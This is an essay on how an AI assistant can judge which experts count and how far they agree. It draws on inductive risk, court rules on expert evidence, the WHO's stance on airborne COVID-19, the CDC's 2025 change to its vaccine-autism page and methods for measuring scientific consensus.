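The argument from inductive risk, well known in the philosophy of science, holds that factual claims can't be cleanly separated from value judgments. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more certainty that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

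Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the cost of asserting it if it is false, and b the cost of withholding it if it is true. Asserting it does less expected harm when (1 − p)a < pb, that is, when

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose two toxicologists both put the probability that a food additive is safe at 92%. One thinks wrongly calling it safe would be 9 times as bad as wrongly withholding approval, so she needs to be at least 90% sure and says it is safe. The other thinks it would be 19 times as bad, needs to be at least 95% sure, and does not call it safe. A survey would record a disagreement even though they read the evidence the same way.

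Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She showed that such choices come up long before the conclusion, for example when pathologists decide whether a borderline patch on a rat's liver is a tumour. Pathologists who read the same slides from a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, had counted different numbers of tumours. In her view, values may help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but they must never replace it.

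Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and let others act on them. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and since the scientist can't know which, no single threshold would suit both. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that "the probability is 92%" is itself a claim that someone has to accept. Gregor Betz, in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), argues that scientists can hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range or stating only what is possible.

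Jeffrey's reply suits an AI assistant particularly well, because the same mistake would have very different consequences for its millions of users. The assistant should usually give the probability or the spread of expert opinion and let the user set the threshold. Betz's hedging works less well, since a range wide enough to be beyond doubt may be useless to the councillor. Douglas was right about the choices made within the underlying studies, and neither reply addresses them. The split between facts and values is therefore approximate, but it is still good enough to prevent a poll about supply from being used to decide whose interests count.

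### The sample answer on taxing the wealthy

OpenAI includes a model answer to "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*. The answer says that higher taxes can raise significant revenue, which could improve life for people on low incomes, and that some proponents consider them fairer. It then gives the opponents' case that such taxes could discourage investment, slow growth and drive the wealthy or their money abroad. It concludes that the decision involves revenue, economic impact and values.

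In the debate over raising the top tax rate, only the question of fairness is a value judgment. The effects on revenue, on whether money leaves and on growth are factual questions, and economists have studied most of them. In 2012, Emmanuel Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz reviewed research on how taxpayers respond to tax rates. Their preferred estimates imply that reported income rises by 0.12% to 0.40% when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar, so a higher top rate in the US would have raised money, though less than if nobody reacted. Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) examined 13 years of tax returns from Americans who earned at least a million dollars and found that 2.4% moved to another state in a given year, compared with 2.9% of the whole population. This doesn't settle whether money would leave the country, and the effect on growth is harder to estimate.

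The sample answer mentions none of this. It says what taxes "can" or "could" do, so it makes no false claim, but a reader can't tell a well-studied effect from a speculative one. It also attributes the economic risks to "opponents," which makes them sound like a matter of political taste. OpenAI's guidance asks for attention in proportion to the evidence, though OpenAI presumably wrote the example to illustrate balance, and a short answer has to omit a lot. Part of the trouble may be that the guidance gives separate instructions for factual and moral questions, and this question is both.

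### When a profession leans one way

If most members of a profession share a party, their politics may affect what they report as fact. Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein (2016) checked the voter registrations of professors at 40 leading US universities and found about 4.5 Democrats for every Republican in economics and more than 33 in history.

Gordon and Dahl looked for liberal and conservative blocs in the Chicago panel's answers to 80 questions and found none. Only 6% of responses went against the majority side, and members were far less likely to dissent or be unsure on questions with a large academic literature. But Gordon and Dahl defined consensus loosely, so a question on which 41% were uncertain still qualified if nobody took the opposite side. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that 41 hand-picked people don't represent the profession. In the wider survey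 it cites, Democratic and Republican economists often gave quite different answers, and 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. *IGM, Economic Consensus, and Partisan Bias* reports that Anil Kashyap, who helped set up the panel, said there were no public data on its members' political views, so nobody can check its balance directly.

A profession's political lean distorts its recommendations most, because these include the profession's values, and economists have no special authority on how much a tenant's security is worth. For factual claims, the assistant should check whether experts' answers follow their party. The lean matters much less if Democratic and Republican economists agree on the evidence about jobs, but if they read it differently, the assistant should treat the claim as less settled than the number of economists who support it suggests.

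The consensus on rent control does well on this test, since most economists are Democrats but they reject the claimed benefits of a policy that is more popular on the left. Critics, including one blogger in *Pity the Landlord*, suspect a different bias, a faith in markets that economists of both parties learn in graduate school. Party registrations can't show whether that bias exists. A study like the one from San Francisco is better evidence. That study measured what landlords did after the law changed, and it also found large gains to tenants that someone with a simple faith in markets might have overlooked.

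## Deciding which experts count on a given claim

Once a developer has isolated a factual claim, the assistant's answer can depend on whose agreement counts. Homeopaths treat illness with substances diluted so much that often none of the original substance remains, and presumably almost all homeopaths believe that this works. People who run clinical trials mostly think it doesn't. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed the trials in 2015 and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy was effective for any health condition. If a developer defined the relevant experts as people with a qualification in homeopathy, the assistant would find a consensus far above 90% and recommend homeopathic remedies.

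A developer has to choose the experts separately for each claim. Homeopaths know which remedy their tradition prescribes for a cough, and a user who asks about that should get their answer. But whether the remedy shortens the cough is a question for people who know how to compare treated patients with untreated ones.

### A century of general acceptance in court

American judges have also had to decide which experts count since at least 1923. In *Frye v. United States*, a man on trial for murder wanted to call an expert who had tested his truthfulness by measuring his blood pressure. The appeal court rejected the testimony, holding that a scientific technique must have won "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that this one had not yet done so among physiologists and psychologists. Many courts adopted the rule, and some states, including New York and Illinois,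 still use a version of it.

The Frye test is close to the strict version of the consensus criterion, but it does not define the "particular field". In 1923 the court looked to two broad sciences. If it had asked only professional lie-detector examiners, the technique would probably have passed.

Bite-mark evidence shows what can happen when the experts who count are chosen narrowly. Some dentists believed they could identify an attacker by comparing a wound with a suspect's teeth. In 1975 a California appeal court admitted such evidence while conceding that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. The dentists then formed a professional board that issued its own certificates, and later courts could cite a field that accepted the method. Virginia juries convicted Keith Harward of a murder and rape in 1983 and again at a retrial in 1986, after dentists matched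 his teeth to bites on the victim. Six dentists in all linked him to the marks. DNA tests cleared him in 2016, after he had spent 33 years in prison.

By then, the Supreme Court had replaced the Frye test in federal courts with its ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about a morning sickness drug that two families blamed for birth defects. The Court told judges to examine the reliability of an expert's method themselves. It suggested they consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether it follows set standards. General acceptance became one factor among several. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court added that general acceptance doesn't help show that an expert's testimony is reliable when the discipline itself is unreliable, and gave astrology and necromancy as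 examples.

Judges did too little to examine the science behind bite-mark evidence. They kept admitting it after *Daubert*, often because earlier judges had, even though Chief Justice Rehnquist had worried in that case that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists".

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers who advised the White House, asked what evidence there was that forensic methods worked. It wanted studies in which examiners judge samples whose true source the researchers know, so that the researchers can count the mistakes. Fingerprint comparison passed, though with more errors than many jurors would expect, since the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 by one study and 1 in 18 by another. Bite-mark analysis failed badly. Bite-mark examiners had a consensus that their method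 worked, but when researchers showed about 40 certified examiners photographs of 100 injuries, all of them agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite.

PCAST asked whether anyone had measured forensic examiners' accuracy, which statisticians and experimental scientists are well qualified to judge. Prosecutors and the FBI rejected its report, and critics complained that the council had no practising forensic scientists. That would be a good objection if the council had tried to match a bite mark to someone's teeth.

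### Three tests of standing

The court cases suggest three things to check before counting a group's agreement as evidence:

- *Checked predictions.* Has the group made claims that could have turned out wrong, and has someone compared them with what happened?
- *Open methods.* Can a competent outsider repeat the work, see the data and publish a failure?
- *Fit.* Does the group's training cover this claim, or only a neighbouring one?

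| Group and claim | Checked predictions | Open methods | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters: will it rain tomorrow? | Daily, with good results | Yes | Good |
| Homeopaths: does the remedy work? | Trials, with poor results | Yes, outsiders have run trials | Poor |
| Bite-mark examiners: whose teeth made this mark? | Few, with poor results | Hardly, for decades | Partial: they know teeth, but not how skin distorts a mark |
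| Epidemiologists: do vaccines cause autism? | Many studies, none of the rigorous ones finding a link | Yes, teams in several countries | Good |

No single test is enough to decide which experts count. Homeopathy does well on openness, since anyone can run a trial of a remedy, but it fails on the results of those trials. Historians rarely make predictions, so a developer who required forecasts would have to ignore historians, even though evidence from a newly opened archive can sometimes prove them right or wrong.

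The test of fit needs the most judgment, because a job title is a poor guide to what someone knows. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability only to talk about it fluently. Collins had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. In one experiment, he and a physicist each answered questions about the subject, and nine specialists tried to tell which was which. Seven could not decide, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

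Collins could probably have reviewed a paper sensibly, but he couldn't have built a detector. For an AI developer, this means a fluent commentator or model may explain a field's views well without adding an independent judgment to the count. Under the same distinction, people without credentials can also count as experts. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew how their flocks grazed, which mattered for how the contamination would behave, but government scientists largely ignored them.

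A distinguished scientist may have little standing on a claim outside their own discipline. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills. His 2019 paper of that name mentions Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and then promoted large doses of vitamin C against disease. Ballantyne points out that many important questions belong to several fields at once, so nearly everyone who answers them is trespassing in at least one. This makes it hard to solve the problem by counting only people inside the field.

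### Who was the expert on airborne COVID-19?

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. It said the virus spread mainly through droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and through touch. Its advice came largely from specialists in infection control, who work to stop diseases spreading in hospitals. They held this view because COVID-19 seemed much less contagious than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and because most known infections were among people in close contact.

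Scientists who study aerosols, the fine particles that float in air, thought the WHO had the physics wrong. In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to take airborne spread seriously. Many medical texts treated particles larger than five microns as droplets that fall quickly, but much larger ones can stay up long enough to cross a room. Researchers later traced the five-micron figure partly to work on tuberculosis, where it describes which particles reach deep into the lungs. Droplets that fall within two metres could also hardly explain what happened at a choir practice in Washington State in March 2020, where 52 of the 60 other people there probably or certainly caught the virus from one singer.

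The WHO conceded within days that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It described such spread on its public pages in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" in December 2021.

Each side could accuse the other of speaking outside its expertise. Aerosol scientists are the experts on how long a particle floats, and the infection-control specialists were relying on an old rule from outside their training. Virologists are the experts on whether a floating particle carries enough live virus to infect someone, and hospital specialists probably knew most about which precautions had protected staff. If a developer had split the claim this way in the summer of 2020, no single field would have had the answer. The assistant should have presented both views as reasonable and noted that the physics favoured airborne spread. It could also have added that opening a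 window would do little harm if the aerosol scientists turned out to be wrong.

An assistant that took its answer from the WHO would have presented one side of a divided community as the consensus, though the WHO was at least relying on real experts.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

On November 19, 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page had stated that studies showed no link, according to CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls its earlier position "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that research has not ruled out a role for infant vaccines. The CDC also wrote that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, and that agencies had used the old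 statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy.

The CDC page also accurately reports that official reviews in 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But FactCheck.org, in *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, explains that researchers tested the infant vaccines by suspected cause rather than one at a time. They looked at a mercury-based preservative, then aluminium, then the number of vaccines, and found no link to autism. A Danish study of aluminium in July 2025 covered more than 1.2 million children. The CDC cites one raised risk from its supplementary tables, for Asperger's syndrome in children born in certain years. But the study's secondary analyses made over 540 comparisons, so at the usual 5% threshold about 27 would look significant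 by chance.

Professional bodies reacted within days. The American Medical Association said that decades of studies show no link, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the changes "reckless and harmful". Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, involving more than 5.6 million people in seven countries. In December a WHO committee on vaccine safety reviewed the evidence and again found no link.

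The CDC's own scientists seem to have had no part in the change. KVIA, a Texas television station, reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, directed it. Debra Houry, who had resigned as the agency's chief medical officer that August, told CIDRAP News that scientists "were not involved in any of these decisions". The health department defended the change, saying it brought the site into line with "gold standard science". Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) noted that other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still reported no link between vaccines and autism, so an assistant that searched the CDC's site could have found support for either answer.

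The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" also stayed, with an asterisk. At first the footnote said that the heading remained only because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the senator and physician whose vote Kennedy had needed for his confirmation. In July 2026 Cassidy agreed to support Erica Schwartz as CDC director after changes to the page (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). By September the footnote instead said that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, but the claim about evidence is still on the page.

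Other events in 2026 did not bring the CDC closer to its field. ABC News' *Senate committee advances nomination of Dr. Erica Schwartz* (2026) reported that the agency had lost more than a quarter of its staff and that political appointees with little or no training in medicine or public health had filled its front office. A federal judge put some of Kennedy's changes to vaccine recommendations on hold. In June, Seitz and Tahir's *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* (2026) described his plan to search millions of health records for causes of autism. On August 10, President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for autism, although the order doesn't mention autism directly. By then, Kennedy's research had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*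 (2026). In September, he gave the keynote at a conference of the anti-vaccine group he once chaired, according to PBS News' *RFK Jr. speaks at conference for anti-vaccine group he founded* (2026).

### Whom the public would follow

Days after the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,006 US adults whose advice they would accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about a vaccine's safety.

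| Group | AMA | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 16% |
| Democrats | 43% | 18% |
| Independents and others | 31% | 18% |
| Republicans | 31% | 13% |
| Aged 18–29 | 19% | 24% |
| Aged 65 and over | 50% | 13% |

The AMA led in both parties, but 48% of all adults chose neither body or weren't sure. The result doesn't measure what people believe about the science. The youngest adults were the least inclined to follow the AMA, yet 68% of them, the highest share of any age group, said their view was closer to the CDC's old statement that there is no link. Half of all respondents didn't know which statement was now on the CDC's site.

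The AMA speaks for doctors in general, few of whom study the causes of autism, so the survey doesn't make it the right authority either. Its statement carries weight mostly because it matches what epidemiologists and autism researchers have found. A survey of those researchers would be better evidence than any professional society's press release.

### YouTube's health-authority rule

YouTube chose its experts in the simplest way, by naming official bodies and following them. From 2020 it removed videos that contradicted the WHO or local health authorities on COVID-19, including on how the virus spreads. Taken literally, the rule would have required removing a lecture by Morawska on airborne transmission. In April 2021 YouTube took down a discussion between Florida's governor and several scientists because it contradicted health authorities on masks. One of those scientists, Jay Bhattacharya,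 became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025.

YouTube extended the approach to all approved vaccines in September 2021 and gave the claim that vaccines cause autism as an example of what it would remove. It dropped its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and in September 2025 its parent company told Congress that creators banned under those rules could apply to return. In November 2025 the CDC changed its page. Anyone applying the 2021 vaccine rule in the United States would then have had two authorities that contradicted each other on the autism claim.

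Thousands of moderators could apply the rule quickly, and it kept YouTube from having to judge medicine itself. But an AI assistant needs this shortcut less, because it doesn't have to delete anything and can explain in two sentences that an agency and the experts in its field disagree.

### When an official body and its field part ways

Most of the time an agency's statement is a good summary of what its field thinks, and checking every one would waste effort. A developer needs a procedure for the exceptions:

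1. *Watch for signs of a split.* Several professional bodies object at once, the agency's own scientists say that nobody consulted them, or its pages contradict each other. All three happened with the CDC.
2. *Find out what changed.* If a large new study prompted the revision, the field may be about to follow. If the evidence is mostly old and the leadership is new, the revision says little about the science.
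3. *Go to the field directly.* Read the systematic reviews, the main studies and the assessments of agencies in other countries, and apply the three tests of standing to whoever wrote them.
4. *Decide whether the field is united.* If it is, as on vaccines and autism, the assistant should give the field's answer. If the agency represents one side of a real division, as the WHO did in 2020, it should give both.
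5. *Report the official position as a separate fact.* A parent may need to know what the government recommends, for example because a school or an insurer follows it.
6. *Keep the distrust narrow, and say what would end it.*

In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), the epidemiologist Maureen Durkin said that most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate and helpful. Eric Fombonne, a psychiatrist, would trust new CDC findings only if the agency set out its analyses in advance and released all the data and code. Those are good conditions because the agency could meet them whatever it found.

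The procedure gives developers a way to dismiss any authority they dislike. One safeguard is to publish it and apply it the same way under every government. The procedure would have counted against the WHO in 2020, when many people who now object to the CDC's page were defending official advice.

For the parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism, it leads to something like this:

> No. Researchers in seven countries have looked for a link in more than 40 good studies and haven't found one. The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is the best studied. Researchers have tested several other infant vaccines mainly through their ingredients or in combination, and haven't found a link there either. You may see a statement on the CDC's website that a link has not been ruled out. The health secretary had that statement added in November 2025, reportedly without involving the agency's scientists,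 and the main US societies of children's doctors and infectious-disease specialists reject it.

The explanation of the CDC's change takes up almost half of the answer, but leaving it out would be risky. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) found that when official guidance changes, people online often present the change as proof that the earlier statements were lies. A parent who hears only "no" and then finds the CDC's page could easily conclude that the assistant lied too.

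## Measuring how far experts agree

Once a developer has identified the relevant experts on a claim, researchers can find out what they think by reading their published work, asking them directly, or having a group of them write a joint statement. These methods can give quite different results for the same field, so a developer needs to know which method produced a percentage before using it to exclude a view.

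### Where the 97% figure for climate change comes from

The best-known figure for expert agreement is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Its most famous source counted papers rather than people. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues, examined 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the search terms "global climate change" or "global warming". Two volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, rated each abstract on a scale from explicit endorsement to explicit rejection of human causation, without seeing who wrote it. The two raters disagreed on a third of the abstracts at first and on 16% after discussing their ratings, and another person settled the remaining disagreements.

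About a third of the abstracts (3,896) endorsed human causation and about two thirds (7,930) took no position. Another 78 rejected it, and 40 called the cause uncertain. The 97% figure leaves out the abstracts with no position:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 97.1%

The same data give very different results with other choices:

| Abstracts counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse human causation (3,896) | All abstracts (11,944) | 32.6% |
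| Endorse human causation (3,896) | Those with a position or stated uncertainty (4,014) | 97.1% |
| Do not reject human causation (11,866) | All abstracts (11,944) | 99.3% |
| State that humans are the main cause (64) | All abstracts (11,944) | 0.5% |
| State that humans are the main cause (64) | Those that put the human share above or below half (73) | 87.7% |

Critics prefer smaller counts, such as one that the economics website Econlib (2014) publicised, in which a reader found 64 abstracts that explicitly name humans as the main cause of warming. The critics have a point, because most of the 3,896 abstracts counted as endorsements state or imply that humans are causing warming without saying how much of it. A paper on storing carbon in soil could count as an endorsement just by assuming that this would limit climate change.

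But it makes little sense to count an abstract that takes no position as a sign of doubt. Cook and colleagues replied that researchers seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts, and that the critics' method would show no consensus among geologists on plate tectonics. They had also asked authors to rate their own papers based on the full text. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, the authors rated more than half as endorsing human causation. Among all the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation, although only 14% of the authors replied.

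Tol (2014) objected in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* that most of the papers are about the effects of climate change or climate policy. Someone who writes on carbon taxes is an expert on taxes, not on the causes of warming. The endorsement rate was 92.8% among papers on methods and 94.4% among papers on past climates, two topics closer to the question of causes.

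Tol also estimated that correcting the volunteers' errors would lower the overall figure to 91%. This estimate is much less convincing, because it would reclassify about 290 abstracts with no position as rejections, when the volunteers had found only 78 rejections in total. In their *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2014), Cook and colleagues pointed out that settling the volunteers' disagreements had slightly raised the figure. Tol says he has "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

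Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise with papers published since 2012. They found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 2,718. That makes the consensus 99.85% if silence counts as agreement, and 99.53% if only papers that take a position count. Only 31% of the papers endorsed human causation, explicitly or by implication, about the same share as in the earlier study. Lynas and colleagues would count silence as agreement, because researchers who doubted human causation would be unlikely to publish many studies of climate impacts without mentioning their doubt. This is reasonable for climate change but would be a bad general rule, because if nobody in a field had studied a question, every paper would count as agreement.

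### Asking the experts directly

A survey can put the exact claim to people qualified to judge it. In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) asked Earth scientists whether the planet is getting warmer mostly because of human activity. This largely answers the complaint about the 64 abstracts. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said yes, as did all of those who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years. Among Earth scientists in general the figure was 91%, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*.

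Surveys of small groups of specialists give imprecise results, however. In a 2009 survey, 97.4% of the 77 active climate researchers surveyed agreed that human activity was a significant factor. With a sample that small, the true figure could be from about 91% to 99% because of sampling error alone.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, wants to survey scientists quickly, often and in very large numbers. An early trial about the colour of grass went badly when, according to Coda Story, the replies turned into a debate over whether grass has a colour at all or only reflects light of certain wavelengths.

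*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, describes the first large survey, which followed in June 2023. In most cases a colleague at the same institution emailed each scientist a link to a single statement, which took about ten seconds to rate on a five-point scale. The team invited 20,085 scientists in 12 countries, and 6,807 (34%) replied, which is a high rate for such surveys (Myers and colleagues got about 25%). The statement was that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19, and 93.2% agreed.

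That seems low for such a well-established fact. Field made little difference, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. Wording mattered a great deal at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, where only 78% agreed. Vickers and colleagues suspected that the legal-sounding phrase was the problem. When they asked scientists there instead whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, 142 of 143 agreed.

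People who don't reply are a more serious problem. Halfway through the survey, agreement was 95.2%. The organisers then sent a reminder, and agreement among the scientists who answered after it was only about 89%. If the scientists who never answered resemble those who answered late, the true figure is nearer 91%.

It could in principle be much further off. If a share r of the invited experts reply and a share a of those agree, the share of all invited experts who agree lies between

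ra and ra + (1 − r)

The range for this survey is 32% to 98%. The lower figure is not credible for the cause of COVID-19. But on a politically sensitive question, experts on one side may have good reasons not to respond, so a low response rate can hide a large minority.

The method's main attraction is speed. In 2025, astronomers announced promising signs of life in the atmosphere of a distant planet, K2-18b. Eight days later, researchers surveyed astrobiologists, and only 6.6% of 496 agreed that scientists had probably found life there, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?*. An assistant could have used that number while the story was in the headlines, but the results did not appear in a journal until the following year. Linköping University (2025) reported that by January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers but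 still lacked permanent funding.

### How high the threshold should be

Vickers (2022) proposes in *What is future-proof science?* that a claim will last as long as science does if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. He argues that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

In a review of the book that sets out this argument, Branch (2024) objects that scientists differ in how readily they use words like "fact" and "true". He also finds the diversity condition too convenient. Vickers rules out nineteenth-century physics as a counterexample because about 99% of its physicists were men, without showing that they lacked diverse perspectives. If someone can always judge a past community insufficiently diverse, its mistakes never count against the threshold.

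Under a strict 95% rule, the claim that a virus causes COVID-19 would have passed halfway through the 2023 survey and failed by the end. Vickers and colleagues accept that such scores depend on arbitrary choices, including whether to drop neutral answers and whether to count "strongly agree" double. They recommend using the COVID-19 result as a baseline instead. If their method gives 93% for a claim that hardly any scientist disputes, another claim doesn't need to score higher to count as a solid consensus.

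An AI developer could apply the same idea by including an undisputed claim in every survey of experts. Suppose 93% of toxicologists accept the undisputed claim and 91% accept that a food additive is safe. The additive's safety is then about as settled as the method can show, even though 91% falls short of 95%. If only 70% accept that the additive is safe, the gap is too large for careless answers or awkward wording to explain. Vickers also intends his threshold as a sufficient condition, so a claim that misses it may still be true.

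A low threshold for admitting minority views is even more vulnerable to noise. Nearly 7% of the scientists in the 2023 survey did not agree that a virus causes COVID-19. With a threshold of 5%, a careless developer might count them all as experts who hold another view, though some probably chose "neutral", misread the statement or disagreed just to be contrary. An assistant should include a minority view only if the developer can find qualified people who argue for it.

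### Rating the evidence as well as the agreement

Counting the experts who agree doesn't measure how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore has its authors rate evidence and agreement separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines the scales. Authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they may also use a likelihood term, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

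The IPCC's 2014 report on climate impacts shows why both scales are useful. It estimated that about 2°C of additional warming would cost the world between 0.2% and 2% of its income each year, and rated that estimate as having medium evidence and medium agreement. It also said that losses would more likely than not exceed this range, and rated that claim as having limited evidence but high agreement. An assistant that reported only the agreement would make the second claim sound better established than the first.

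These ratings rest on the judgment of the author teams, as the IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains, rather than on a vote of the whole field. Governments have to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A full assessment takes years, so it can miss recent changes of opinion. Still, for a question it covers, an IPCC report is probably the best single source an assistant could use, because the authors have to explain how they reached each rating.

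Medicine has a similar system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the grade for five reasons: risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

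A 2021 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, gave a rating of moderate certainty to the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. In two observational studies of almost 1.2 million children, the rate of autism among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.01.

GRADE rates a particular body of evidence, while experts also know about other studies and the failure of the original claim. They can therefore overwhelmingly reject the link even though GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence as "moderate". An assistant that translated "moderate certainty" into "experts are moderately sure" would badly understate the consensus. It is just as easy to mistake agreement for strong evidence, because a panel can unanimously recommend a treatment on very weak evidence.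 This is why GRADE keeps the strength of a recommendation separate from the certainty of the evidence.

### Panels and the dissent they hide

Organisations sometimes gather experts and ask them to agree on a text. The US National Institutes of Health ran more than 100 consensus conferences between 1977 and 2013. A panel without a declared stake in the question typically heard two days of evidence, drafted a statement largely overnight and presented it to the press the next day. Doctors got a clear document they could use, but readers often couldn't tell how many panel members had doubts about it.

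The philosopher Miriam Solomon has criticised this approach for years. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), she argues that the conferences mostly took place after researchers had already reached consensus, so they did more to publicise agreement than to create it. She had earlier warned that group discussion puts pressure on dissenters and can lose information that a simple vote would preserve.

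John Beatty, a historian and philosopher of science, studied a panel of geneticists who hid their disagreements about radiation in 1956. His essay *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) shows how panel members can let a statement stand as the group's position without all believing it, so a signature is evidence only that the signer was willing to go along with the statement.

One remedy is for expert panels to publish their votes. Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration do this, and their members usually explain their votes in public. An assistant can then report that a panel split 9 to 4 instead of saying that "experts recommend" something. But people may vote more cautiously when their names are attached, which is an argument for secret ballots with published totals.

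Minority reports also show what the dissenters think. In 1997, a National Institutes of Health panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. In a minority report included in the panel's statement, dissenting members argued that the majority had understated the benefits. Beatty and Alfred Moore (2010) think a visible minority can make a panel more trustworthy if the dissenters accept that the panel considered their arguments properly. This seems right, since a reader who sees the best objection can at least judge whether the majority answered it.

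Delphi panels try to avoid group pressure by keeping answers anonymous. Each expert fills in a questionnaire, sees a summary of everyone's answers and answers again, often for two or three rounds. The panel produces ratings and usually a list of the statements that reached some level of agreement. In an early experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US arms production by a given amount. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000. By the last round, the highest estimate was two or three times the lowest.

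Nobody has tested the answer, so it is impossible to know whether the experts on a Delphi panel moved closer to the truth or just to one another. The final round therefore overstates the number of independent judgments behind it. The organisers should also publish the first-round ratings, and an assistant should rely more on those when it reports how far the experts agreed. Organisers also choose what counts as consensus. A 2014 review of 100 Delphi studies found a median threshold of 75%, well below the 95% that Vickers wants, and some studies never defined consensus.

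### Using a language model to read a whole field

Nobody has surveyed experts on most questions, but the experts have usually published papers about them. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (June 2026), Cheng, He and colleagues tested whether a language model could work out from papers what experts in a divided field think. They chose high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the cause for decades.

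The researchers started with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms. A small OpenAI model, guided by 25 expert-chosen examples, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). It found some support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

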